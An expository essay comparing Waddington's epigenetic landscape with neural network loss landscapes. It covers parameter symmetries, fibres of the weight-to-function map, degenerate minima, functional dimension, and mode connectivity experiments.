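# Weight space, function space and degenerate minima: where Waddington's landscape fits neural network training

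## What stands for the ball: a cell's state, a network's weights, or its function

Waddington's landscape is a picture of how embryos develop. A ball sits at the top of a slope, and valleys run down the slope, forking and deepening. The end of each valley stands for a finished kind of tissue or cell. The biologist Conrad Hal Waddington (1905–1975) worked on the image for decades, and biologists still print it. People who study artificial neural networks have a similar picture, the loss landscape, in which training a network means moving a point downhill across a surface whose height measures error. Stages of training can be matched to stages of development only if the positions of the ball and the point mean comparable things. The ball's position usually means the state of a cell, while the point's position means the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Very different weights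 can make a network do exactly the same thing.

### Waddington's ball

Waddington's landscape took more than twenty years to reach its familiar form. *Compelled by the Diagram* (Allen, 2015) traces it to a photograph Waddington printed in 1935 of a railway yard, where wagons run down a hump and points sort them into sidings. In 1939 he replaced the branching tracks with branching valleys, because a valley's sides could represent all the other genes that help keep development on course. He illustrated the idea with a river in 1940, rolling eggs in 1956, and a single ball in 1957.

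That last version comes from Waddington's *The strategy of the genes* (1957), which has two drawings of it. *The landscape metaphor in development* (Fusco, Carrer and Serrelli, 2014) describes the first as a tilted, moulded surface with a marble about to roll down. Near the top the valleys are shallow and run together. Lower down they fan out, and each ends at the bottom edge in a hollow that represents one differentiated state. The marble can reach fewer hollows as it descends, just as a developing tissue gradually loses the capacity to become other things. The ridges also get higher on the way down, so a push of a given size has less and less effect. Waddington called this canalisation. *The Role of Genes in the Epigenetic System* (Waddington, 1956) gives the example of fly tissue that becomes either a leg or a wing, hardly ever something intermediate, and tends to return to the normal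 result after a mild disturbance.

The second drawing shows the surface from underneath, where guy-ropes pull it into shape. The ropes stand for gene products, the connections between ropes for interactions between those products, and the pegs that anchor the ropes in the ground for genes. Outside influences can send the marble into one valley rather than another, but they do not appear on the surface.

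Sources differ on whether the ball stands for a cell or something larger. Ferrell (2012), in *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, says that the balls are cells, as do most modellers. Waddington's own wording suggests something larger. In 1935 he compared an embryo to a whole set of trucks, and in 1956 he described a "developing mass of tissue" on the path. His 1957 book calls the landscape "a rough and ready picture of the developing embryo". Towards Dolly's *Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape* (2012), a library blog post, quotes that passage just after explaining the ball as a cell. Cortini, Barbi and colleagues (2016), in *The physics of epigenetics*, describe the ball as an organism in their introduction and as a cell in the figure caption. The conference abstract *On phenotypic variation and Waddington's Landscape* attributes the cell version to Francis Crick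 and the whole-embryo version to Waddington.

Fusco and colleagues offer the most usable answer, that the marble can be any developing system, from part of a cell to an organism. In each case, its position represents the system's state. In a 1940 passage that Allen quotes, Waddington wrote of "the point representing its disturbed state". In practice, the axes are much easier to specify for a cell than for an embryo.

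### Valleys as attractors

A cell's state can be described by the amount of each gene product in it. If each amount has its own axis, the state at any moment is a point in a space. A dynamical system is a rule that gives the direction and speed of the state's change at each point. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move towards. On the modern reading of Waddington's landscape, the valleys are attractors, and a cell type is a pattern of gene activity that the cell's own circuits maintain.

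Nicol-Benoit, le Goff and Michel (2013), in *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics*, work this out for the smallest possible case, a single gene whose protein F stimulates its own production. The protein acts on the gene only in pairs. With F for the total amount of protein and F₂ for the amount of pairs, the rate of change is

dF/dt = s₀ + s₁F₂/(K + F₂) − rF.

The first term is slow background production. The second is self-stimulated production, which can rise to at most s₁, and K measures how easily the pairs fall off the DNA. The third is loss. The height of the landscape at F is minus the integral of this rate, so the surface always slopes down in the direction F is changing. For suitable constants, the rate is zero at three amounts of F. The lowest and highest are at the bottoms of two valleys, and the middle one is on the ridge between them. Cells with the same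 gene can therefore settle into two lasting states. If the protein acted singly, or if it inhibited its own gene, there would be only one valley.

The constants determine the shape of the surface, not a position on it, and both genes and signals act through them. If a signal speeds up the destruction of F, r grows. If r grows enough, the upper valley disappears and the state moves down into the lower one, where it stays after the signal stops. Ferrell reports that a valley also disappears in a model of cell-fate induction, whereas Waddington drew one valley splitting into two.

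A landscape for two genes is a surface over a plane, with one horizontal axis for each gene. *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification* presents one for two genes that inhibit each other and stimulate themselves. Nicol-Benoit and colleagues explain that in such landscapes, stem cells sit in a raised basin where both genes are active, and the two differentiated types sit in lower basins with one active gene each. A third gene would need a third horizontal axis, which can't be drawn. They therefore object to Waddington's view from below, in which many genes pull on a surface with only two horizontal dimensions.

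A cell's dynamics may also have no landscape to draw. A dynamical system has a potential, a height whose slope gives the motion everywhere, only under certain conditions, and Fusco and colleagues point out that most real physical systems don't meet them. For example, a cell whose gene activity runs in a cycle would have to roll downhill the whole way and end up where it started, which is impossible. Some modellers get around this by adding a second, rotating force that pushes the cell off the line of steepest descent, so it no longer moves quite like a marble on a slope.

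### Training as descent

Biologists start from the motion and look for a height that would explain it, whereas in neural network training the designer picks the height first and the motion follows from it.

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights (also called parameters). A very small one is

f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

which takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has three weights, a, b₁ and b₂. Multiplied out, it computes c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where c₁ = ab₁ and c₂ = ab₂, or c = ab for short. So three weights go in, but two numbers settle everything that the network does.

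The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the desired ones on the training data. In this example, the desired function has coefficients c* = (2, 0), and the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one). The loss is half the average squared error, which then equals half the squared distance between c and c*. Gradient descent, the basic training method, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. If training starts from a = 1 and b = (1, 1), the network computes c = (1, 1) and its loss is 1. The slope is 0 along a, −1 along b₁ and +1 along b₂. A step of a tenth of the slope leaves a unchanged, changes b to (1.1, 0.9) and lowers the loss to 0.81. Training repeats this many times, usually with a small random batch of the data at each step, which makes the path jitter.

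The loss landscape plots the loss as height above weight space, which has one axis per weight, so each point in weight space is one complete setting of the network. Each point in function space is an input-output function, regardless of which weights produce it. The parameter-to-function map sends each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. For the small model, it sends (a, b₁, b₂) to (ab₁, ab₂). This map is many-to-one. For example, a = 1 with b = (1, 1) and a = 2 with b = (½, ½) both give c = (1, 1), so the two settings produce the same output for every input.

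Nobody can record what a large network does with every possible input, so researchers choose a finite set of inputs and list the outputs. The space of such lists is prediction space. If the chosen inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the function c = (1, 1) becomes the list (1, 1, 2). With the single input (1, 0), however, the list contains just c₁, so functions that differ only in c₂ share the same point.

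### The mismatch

| | Waddington's landscape, modern reading | Loss landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Amounts of gene products in the cell | Weights of the network |
| Height | A potential that modellers derive from the cell's dynamics, if it has one | The loss, which the designer chooses |
| What shapes the surface | Regulatory interactions between genes; outside signals | The network's architecture, the training data, the kind of loss |
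| What an observer sees | The cell's type and behaviour | The network's outputs, hence its function |

The word "parameter" changes sides between the two columns. In the one-gene model the parameters are K, r and the other constants, which shape the surface, while a network's parameters are the ball's coordinates. It is tempting to call the weights the network's genes, but a cell keeps its genes while it differentiates, and the weights are the very thing that training changes. (The likeness is better for the genotype-phenotype map, the biologists' name for the relation between genes and visible traits.)

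Saying that two cells have ended up in the same valley usually means that they are the same type. The matching claim about two networks would be that they compute the same function, but networks that do so can lie in different valleys of the loss landscape. For example, the weights a = 1, b = (2, 0) and a = −1, b = (−2, 0) both give the target, c = (2, 0), at zero loss. Yet any continuous path between them must pass through a = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 2, so a ridge separates them. In Waddington's drawing, two valleys separated by a ridge represent different fates, whereas these two represent the same one.

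The biologist's ball also has a position far more detailed than a cell type, because that position is a list of gene-product amounts. The amounts fluctuate at random, and Nicol-Benoit and colleagues describe how the circuits cancel the fluctuations so that the cell keeps its type. They also recount a 2005 experiment by Huang and colleagues on HL60 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. Two different chemicals each turned these cells into neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell. The gene network settled in the same state both times, but the changes along the way were completely different, with some genes rising under one treatment and falling under the other.

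Biologists disagree about what the landscape's axes represent. Fusco and colleagues compare Jonathan Slack's reading, in which the axes are the concentrations of substances in the cell, with Melinda Fagan's, in which one horizontal axis is time and the other is the phenotype, the visible outcome. Slack's reading is closer to weight space, and Fagan's is closer to function space.

Still, the surplus detail differs between cells and networks. In a cell, at least in models where the attractor is a single point, the state moves back after a small displacement, and the many molecular states that count as one type form a cloud around that point. In the small network, a can grow from 1 to 2 while b shrinks from (2, 0) to (1, 0), keeping their product the same. The loss is zero the whole way, so no slope pulls the weights back to where they were.

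### One probe in each space

In the preprint *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) explicitly use Waddington's picture to compare a cell's configuration space with a network's. They ask whether training, like development, runs through stages separated by recognisable milestones. They studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict text; the others had about 50,000 each and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input.

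Their first probe, in weight space, estimates the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss is around the current weights. Roughly, the coefficient is lower where the weights can move more with little effect on the loss. Their second probe tracks the network's outputs on a fixed sample of inputs, recorded at successive moments of training. With n inputs and m outputs for each, every recording is a single point with mn coordinates. They call the space of these points function space, though in the terms above it is prediction space. They projected the points onto the few directions of greatest variation, smoothed them into a curve, and looked for places where the curve turns sharply or seems to circle a fixed point. They found stages in training with both probes.

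It is harder to say which space the landscape lies in. Hoogland and colleagues argue for a simple landscape "in the sense of Waddington" from geometric features they found at some milestones on the curve of outputs. But they set out to probe the loss surface, whose slope gradient descent follows in weight space. In Waddington's drawing, the marble's position on the slope showed both what the tissue was becoming and which way it would go next. Whether any one space can show both for a network is an open question, and the answer depends first on how the many weight settings that produce the same function are arranged.

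## How different weights compute the same function

The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. In the small model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), a setting computes the target c = (2, 0) if ab₁ = 2 and ab₂ = 0. So a can be any number except zero, and b must be (2/a, 0). On a plot of b₁ against a, this fibre is a hyperbola with two separate branches, one for positive a and one for negative a. The fibre of any other nonzero c has the same shape, with b = c/a.

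Multiplying b by a nonzero number t and dividing a by t generates the whole curve as t varies. This rescaling leaves the function unchanged at every setting in weight space, so it is a symmetry. Larger networks have many more symmetries. They also have redundancy that appears only at particular settings, which makes some fibres much bigger than others.

### Symmetries and their counts

Most networks have hidden units, which stand between the inputs and the outputs. A network with one input, one output and a single layer of h hidden units computes

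f(x) = d + u₁σ(v₁x + s₁) + … + uₕσ(vₕx + sₕ).

Each unit has an incoming weight v, an outgoing weight u and a constant s, its bias. The activation function σ is a fixed curve that makes the network nonlinear.

The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so two units can exchange all their weights without changing f. With h units there are h! orderings. If σ is tanh, an S-shaped curve with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's u, v and s together also leaves f unchanged, because the minus signs cancel. Each unit can be flipped or not, which gives 2ʰ combinations. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 2¹⁰ × 10! equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion, and a Waddington-style drawing in weight space would have to show the same fate at each of them.

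Swaps and flips jump from one setting of the weights to another, but other symmetries change the weights continuously. The most common activation function with a continuous symmetry is ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive t, ReLU(tz) = t·ReLU(z), so a unit's incoming weight and bias can be multiplied by t and its outgoing weight divided by t without changing the function. Each hidden unit therefore adds one direction in weight space along which the function stays the same. For an activation that squares its input, the outgoing weight must be divided by t² instead.

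The symmetry is much larger in attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions in a text. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each position, using matrices W_Q and W_K. The match between one position's query and another's key sets how much information passes between them. Two more matrices, W_V and W_O, transform what passes. Only the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O affect the output. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, set out, any invertible matrix G can therefore go in between, because

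(W_QG⁻¹)(W_KGᵀ)ᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ.

A second invertible matrix H can do the same for the other pair, replacing W_V and W_O with W_VH⁻¹ and HW_O. In a head of width 64, G and H have 64² entries each, giving 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions. If the vectors that enter the head have 512 coordinates, its four matrices have 131,072 weights, so one direction in sixteen is redundant. This count assumes that nothing else acts on the queries and keys before the match. Rescaling the small model is the simplest case of this symmetry, where the inserted matrix is the single number t.

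A network has the symmetries of all its parts, so the numbers of equivalent arrangements multiply and the numbers of free directions add. For example, swapping whole attention heads leaves the network's function unchanged. The softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

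### When symmetries explain the whole fibre

Knowing some symmetries doesn't rule out other coincidences. Zhao and colleagues call a set of symmetries complete if it can carry any setting in a fibre to any other setting in the same fibre. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992 comes close to this. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates it. A setting is reducible if it meets at least one of these conditions:

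- some unit has outgoing weight zero;
- some unit has incoming weight zero, so its output is constant;
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias;
- two units have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases.

All other settings are irreducible. Two irreducible settings compute the same function exactly when swaps and sign flips turn one into the other, so with ten units the fibre of an irreducible setting consists of those 3.7 billion isolated points. Sussmann also showed that a setting is reducible exactly when a network with fewer hidden units can compute the same function.

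Reducible settings have no volume in weight space, so a random draw from a continuous distribution would almost never hit one. Farrugia-Roberts reasonably argues that they are still worth studying, because training doesn't draw weights at random and a function that needs fewer units may be an attractive solution.

Uniqueness also holds for deeper tanh networks. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved that the function determines the network up to its obvious symmetries, provided that the weights and biases meet certain conditions, which almost every setting does. For example, no weight or bias may be zero, and certain ratios of weights may not equal fractions with denominators below a set bound.

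Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, studied polynomial activation functions. If σ(z) = z², rescaling works as described above, and the fibres are infinite. But if σ contains both z² and z³, the outgoing weight would have to be divided by t² to compensate for one term and by t³ for the other, which is possible only when t = 1. Their theorem concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. For a typical polynomial of high enough degree, almost every function such a network can compute comes from only finitely many settings. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the input, almost every function comes from just one.

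For a single hidden layer of ten units, the proof requires a polynomial of degree above 14,400, though this bound is probably very loose. The theorem doesn't extend to every continuous activation function, even though polynomials can approximate any of them over a bounded range. A polynomial close to ReLU may have finite fibres while ReLU has infinite ones. With the polynomial, moving the weights in the directions that were free for ReLU still changes the function very little, but a count of exact duplicates misses these directions.

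### The fibre over zero

The small model computes the zero function, c = (0, 0), if a = 0 or if b = (0, 0). The weights with a = 0 form a plane in weight space, since b can be anything, and those with b = (0, 0) form a line, since a can be anything. The plane and the line cross at the origin and together make up the fibre over zero.

Some weight settings compute the same function even though rescaling can't turn one into the other. With a = 0, the settings b = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) both compute zero, but no multiple of (1, 0) equals (0, 1). Rotating b from one to the other isn't a symmetry either, because it changes the function whenever a is nonzero. This extra freedom exists only because b has no effect on the output when a = 0.

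The origin is a singularity of this fibre. Any piece of the hyperbola looks like a straight line when magnified enough, and the plane looks flat everywhere except at the origin. There, a line passes through the plane, and no amount of magnification makes the two look like a single flat piece.

The fibre's points also differ in what a small step away from them can do. If a changes by da and b by db, then to first order c changes by

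dc = b·da + a·db.

When a is not zero, c can move in any direction in its plane. When a = 0 and b is not zero, only the first term remains, so c can move only along b. At the origin both terms vanish, and a small step has no first-order effect on c. The same function can therefore have two, one or no independent directions of first-order change, depending on which weights the network uses to compute it.

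The zero function has a two-dimensional fibre, mostly, while every other function has a one-dimensional one. The reason is that zero demands so little. Once a = 0 has done the job, both entries of b are spare. In a multilayer perceptron, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves its incoming weights free in the same way, so a silent unit with 100 inputs adds 100 free directions. Shahverdi and colleagues use this to put a lower bound on the size of the fibre wherever part of a network is inactive. It is why simpler functions, in the sense of functions that a smaller network could compute, can have larger fibres. (How much volume lies close to such a fibre is a further question, which singular learning theory addresses.)

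*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) gives an exact account of spare capacity in networks without activation functions. Such a network multiplies its input by a chain of matrices, and the rank of their product is the number of independent directions its output can take. The weight settings that give a particular product of rank r divide into pieces. The number of pieces and the number of constraints on each are the same as for the settings that give zero in a network with r fewer units in every layer, including the input and output layers. In effect, r units per layer compute the function, and the rest form a smaller network that computes zero. For the small model at rank zero, the pieces are the plane and the line.

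Weights can have extra freedom even when no unit is silent or duplicated. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, call a setting regular if symmetries supply every direction that leaves the function unchanged to first order. Besides vanishing and colliding units, they exclude settings where the units' outputs, or the derivatives of those outputs, are linearly dependent. For example, two squaring units can compute x₁² + x₂², the squared length of the input. By Pythagoras, any other pair of perpendicular axes gives the same sum, so the two units' weight vectors can turn together through any angle without changing the function, although both units are active and neither duplicates the other.

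The word "singular" has another meaning in function space. The set of all functions that a given architecture can compute, called the neuromanifold, may have edges, cusps or places where it crosses itself. Shahverdi and colleagues call those points singular, whereas in singular learning theory the word describes weight settings at which some direction has no first-order effect. The two kinds of singularity need not coincide. Every setting of the small model is singular in the weight-space sense, because three weights control only two numbers, yet its neuromanifold is the whole plane of c, which is smooth everywhere. Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* that linear networks compute the matrices of bounded rank. For a network with three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, these are the matrices of rank two or less. By contrast with the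 small model's plane, this set is not smooth at the matrices of rank one or zero, which an even narrower network could produce.

### Uneven redundancy in ReLU networks

Extra redundancy is confined to a set of zero volume in tanh networks, but ReLU networks have it over whole regions of weight space. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), give a way to measure it. The functional dimension of a setting of the weights is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. It equals the largest rank, over all finite sets of inputs, of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Because of rescaling, it cannot exceed the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units.

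Their first example is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with a ReLU on the output as well as the hidden units. It has seven weights and biases, so the functional dimension is at most five. Some settings reach that maximum. At one of them, the function starts flat, bends into one slope and then bends into another. Five numbers describe it: the positions of the two bends, the two slopes and the starting height.

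At other settings the functional dimension is only two. Suppose one hidden unit is active only where the sum reaching the output is already negative, and its outgoing weight lowers that sum further. The final ReLU returns zero there with or without the unit, so the unit's three parameters have no effect. The other four affect only the position of a single bend and the slope after it, which leaves five free directions instead of two.

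Any setting of the seven numbers with these signs puts the network in this situation. If each sign were positive or negative with equal probability, one random setting in 128 would have this pattern, so the redundancy is not exceptional in such a small network. It is less clear how often it occurs in large networks. Grigsby and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that a random network contains a unit that stays off for every input, even after a small change in the weights. The bound is about 5 percent for ten layers of ten units and under 0.02 percent for twenty layers of twenty. But they describe it as extremely weak, and it leaves out units that are active but have no effect, like the one in the example. Zhao and colleagues report experiments from 2023 in which redundancy beyond swaps and rescaling became less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

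Even a single fibre can be uneven. The seven-number network can compute ReLU(x + 1) as

ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1)

or as

ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 2)).

The first version has functional dimension at least four, and the second has two. No continuous symmetry of the weight space could map one to the other, because it would also have to match up the functions that small weight changes can reach from each. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in which functions they can compute after a small change to their weights.

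The identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) leads to another kind of redundancy, which doesn't require dead units. A unit that bends the function can be reversed, so that it is active where it used to be inactive, if other units supply the missing linear term z. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes typical fibres in these terms. Some hidden units produce the bends, each in one of two possible orientations, and the rest act linearly over the relevant range. These linear units have to supply whatever linear term is missing, and they can usually do so in a continuous family of ways.

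The redundancy grows again when outputs are compared only on a finite set of inputs. The number of independent changes to the outputs can't exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs per input. So if a network has a million weights, one output and 1,000 training examples, then to first order at most 1,000 independent directions in weight space can affect its training predictions at any point in training. With the single input (1, 0), the settings of the small model that give the same prediction form a surface rather than a curve.

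### How a spare unit joins the copies

Redundancy also affects whether the copies of a function are connected. The settings a = 1, b = (2, 0) and a = −1, b = (−2, 0) lie on different branches of the small model's hyperbola. Suppose the model gains a second hidden unit with weights a′ and b′, so that it computes c = ab + a′b′, and suppose that a′ and b′ start at zero. The following path then connects the two branches without ever changing the function:

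1. Move b′ to (−2, 0). This has no effect, because a′ = 0.
2. Lower a from 1 to 0 while lowering a′ from 0 to −1 at the same rate. The sum stays at (2, 0).
3. Move b to (−2, 0), which is harmless now that a = 0.
4. Lower a from 0 to −1 while raising a′ from −1 back to 0. Then return b′ to zero.

The ridge between the two settings is still there if the second unit stays at zero, but the path goes around it. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) gives the general rule for linear networks. The fibre over a matrix of rank r has 2ᵏ connected parts, where k is the number of hidden layers with exactly r units. The small model has one hidden layer with one unit, so a nonzero c, which has rank one, gives two parts. If c = 0, the rank is zero, so k is zero and the fibre has one part. Adding the second hidden unit makes k zero for nonzero c too, so that fibre also has one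 part.

Farrugia-Roberts proves a similar result for tanh networks. Suppose a network has ten hidden units but nine could compute its function. The tenth can have outgoing weight zero and any incoming weight and bias. It can have incoming weight zero and produce a constant, which the output bias d cancels. Or it can copy another unit's incoming weight and bias and share that unit's outgoing weight. The first two options give surfaces in weight space and the third gives lines, and they meet where their conditions overlap. A spare unit can take over the weights of any other unit, which then becomes the spare, and repeating such moves carries out every swap and sign flip continuously. So the fibre is a single connected set, whereas a function that needs all ten units has 3.7 billion separate settings. If half the units or fewer are enough, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any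 two settings in the fibre.

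## What the low-loss valleys in weight space contain

All the weights in one fibre compute the same function, so they all have the same loss. If that function fits the training data perfectly, its fibre runs along the bottom of a valley. But the bottom of the valley can be much larger than the fibre. The loss compares outputs with targets only on the training data, so the valley may also contain functions that agree on that data and differ elsewhere. Two networks in the valley that compute different functions would not have met the same fate.

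### Counting the dimensions of a minimum

Suppose a network has n weights and fits m numbers exactly, where m is the number of training examples times the number of outputs for each. Each fitted number gives an equation the weights must satisfy. If the equations are independent, each one removes a dimension, and the weights with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension n − m. Zhao and colleagues cite Cooper's 2018 work on the high dimension of such minima.

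The count holds only if an exact fit exists, the outputs vary smoothly with the weights, and the matrix of derivatives of the m outputs has rank m. Where the rank drops, the surface can be larger or cross itself, as the fibre over zero does. The count also doesn't apply directly to most classifiers, which are trained on cross-entropy. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and no finite weights bring it to zero.

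In the small model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), whitened data give two independent equations, ab₁ = 2 and ab₂ = 0, however many examples there are. The model has three weights, so the solutions form a one-dimensional curve, the hyperbola ab₁ = 2 with b₂ = 0. If (1, 0) is the only training input, the second equation disappears and b₂ is also free. Changing b₂ can then move c = (ab₁, ab₂) from (2, 0) to (2, 5) without changing the loss.

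Suppose a ReLU network with a million weights, 5,000 hidden units and one output fits 1,000 examples exactly. Subtracting the number of examples from the number of weights gives its minimum 999,000 dimensions, and rescaling accounts for only 5,000 of them. Unless the network has much other redundancy at that setting of the weights, most of the remaining dimensions change the function somewhere outside the training data. Zhao and colleagues write that symmetry accounts for much of the degeneracy of minima, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Their claim fits better when the data outnumber the weights, as they do for many language models. An exact fit is then unlikely, and the only directions guaranteed to be flat are those that leave the function unchanged.

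### Equal loss without equal functions

When the loss is above zero, two settings can have the same loss even if they produce different outputs on the training data. In the small model, c = (1, 0) and c = (3, 0) both have a loss of ½, although one gives outputs three times as large as the other.

Zhao and colleagues sort transformations of the weights by what they preserve. Some preserve the output for every input, while others preserve only the loss. Their example of the second kind uses a linear network that learns without labels, from a loss that depends only on the inner products between its outputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes them but not the loss. A transformation can also preserve the outputs on one batch of data, or the average loss over a distribution, with no guarantee for other inputs.

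Near-ties in loss are just as important in practice as exact ties. Suppose x₂ has a variance of 0.0001 in the training data instead of 1. The function c = (2, 3) then has a loss of only 0.00045, even though it outputs 3 instead of 0 for the input (0, 1).

The usual measure of flatness is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. At a = 1, b = (2, 0), with whitened data, they are 5, 1 and 0. The zero is for the direction that rescales a and b, which leaves the function unchanged. If the variance of x₂ falls to 0.0001, the eigenvalue 1 also falls to 0.0001, but moving in that direction still changes the function. Many eigenvalues near zero therefore can't show whether a valley contains one function or many.

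Trained networks may not be at exact minima. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found that the smallest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian was almost always negative throughout training, though small compared with the largest. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

Splitting a hidden unit in two produces another kind of flat line. At a critical point, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. If a unit in a network at such a point is replaced by two copies that divide its outgoing weight u into αu and (1 − α)u, varying α traces a line in the larger network's fibre. Every point on this line is critical, because the slope for each copy's incoming weight is α or 1 − α times the old slope, which was zero, and the slopes for the outgoing weights are also zero. Fukumizu and Amari described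 such lines in 2000.

The line can be a minimum in one stretch and a saddle in another. If the copies' incoming weights move apart by (1 − α)t and −αt, the first-order effects on the function cancel, and the loss changes by an amount proportional to α(1 − α)t². That product is positive for α between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range, so if separating the copies raises the loss inside the range, it lowers the loss outside it. If the fit is already exact, the constant of proportionality is zero. Gradient descent can therefore be stuck at one point on the line but able to reduce the loss from another, even though the network computes the same function at both. Zhao and colleagues report a 2021 proof by Şimşek and co-authors that, in tanh networks with several layers, one spare unit per layer connects the permuted copies of the network.

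### Paths between trained networks

Researchers commonly explore a valley by training two networks and looking for a low-loss path between them. The simplest path is a straight line in weight space, which mixes each weight of one network with the matching weight of the other. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at a point on the line exceeds the two endpoint losses mixed in the same proportions.

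The straight line between two solutions can cross a loss barrier even when a zero-loss path connects them. In the small model, a = 1 with b = (2, 0) and a = 4 with b = (½, 0) both compute the target. Halfway along the straight line between them, a = 2.5 and b = (1.25, 0), so c₁ is 3.125 and the loss is 0.63. The loss stays at zero along the hyperbola that connects the same two settings.

In 2018, groups led by Garipov and by Draxler found curved low-loss paths between trained networks, a phenomenon now called mode connectivity. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe these paths as polygonal lines or smooth Bézier curves along which the loss is nearly constant. Yunis says the networks at the endpoints shared an initialisation, but Zhao and colleagues describe them as independently trained. Benton and co-authors (2021) later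 extended the paths to volumes of several dimensions.

Continuous symmetries can explain some of these paths, and spare units can explain others. But a search for a low-loss curve only has to keep the loss low, so the function may change along the curve it finds.

Straight low-loss lines are rarer. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that researchers commonly find them either when the networks share an early part of their training or when someone has first reordered the units of one network to match the other's.

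### Lining up the units

Entezari and co-authors conjectured in 2021 that straight-line barriers between independently trained networks would generally vanish once permutations were taken into account. Ainsworth and co-authors then introduced Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding the permutation. One of them pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. According to Yunis, this removed the barriers for wide networks but not for standard ResNets, which are image classifiers with shortcuts around their layers. Theus and colleagues add that it worked for ResNets with a different normalisation step.

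Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, took the more direct approach of building networks without the symmetries. In their more successful design, some of each unit's incoming weights stay fixed at random values throughout training. Every unit has a different pattern of fixed weights, so no two units are interchangeable. They measured how far the loss at the midpoint of the line between two trained networks exceeded the average of the two networks' losses, using at least five pairs of networks per case.

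| Network and data | Ordinary pair | Pair aligned by permutation | Pair with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, handwritten digits | 0.188 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
| The same ResNet, eight times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |

Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a cross-entropy of about 2.3, so the midpoint of two ordinary-width ResNets does worse than guessing. Permutations clearly account for part of the barrier, and for more of it in wide networks, but the ordinary-width ResNet still had a barrier of 2.041 after alignment. Lim and colleagues point out that the algorithm may have missed the best permutation, or that other symmetries may matter.

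But fixing some of the weights affects more than the symmetries. Both networks in a pair have the same fixed weights, which Lim and colleagues made much larger than typical trained weights. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) prove that as the trained part of a ReLU layer shrinks relative to the fixed part, the layer's outputs along the line between the two networks approach a simple mix of its outputs at the two ends. The barrier may therefore be low partly because the two networks have so much in common from the start. Bürgin and colleagues also argue that strong fixed weights limit what a network can learn.

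Results from Lim and colleagues' other design support the suspicion that exact symmetries aren't the whole explanation. This design replaces the activation function with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix. The change provably rules out the activation's usual permutation and rescaling symmetries, yet the barrier for the ordinary-width ResNet was still 2.521.

Bürgin and colleagues suggest why a broken symmetry may survive in practice. A unit that doesn't receive one pixel as input may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels, because real inputs occupy only part of the input space. Two units with different missing inputs can then still be interchangeable on real data.

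The paper's example has four input coordinates, but the data vary in only two directions, (1, ε, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, ε). One unit receives only the first and fourth coordinates. It can detect the second direction through the fourth coordinate, but the signal there is only ε, so its weight must be 1/ε times as large as for a unit that receives the third coordinate, or ten times as large if ε is 0.1. Using the fourth coordinate in place of the third requires almost no extra weight when ε is close to one, and is impossible when ε is zero.

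So whether a symmetry is broken in practice depends on the data as well as the architecture. In a separate theorem, Bürgin and colleagues give a lower bound on how far apart random fixed weights keep a layer's units, measured on the data. For m units and data that vary in k directions, the bound contains the factor m^(−2/k). With 1,000 units, that factor is 0.001 for two directions and 0.87 for a hundred. Their theory treats one layer at a time and assumes that the inputs lie in a flat subspace, but it shows how two networks can be interchangeable on the data and still compute different functions away from it.

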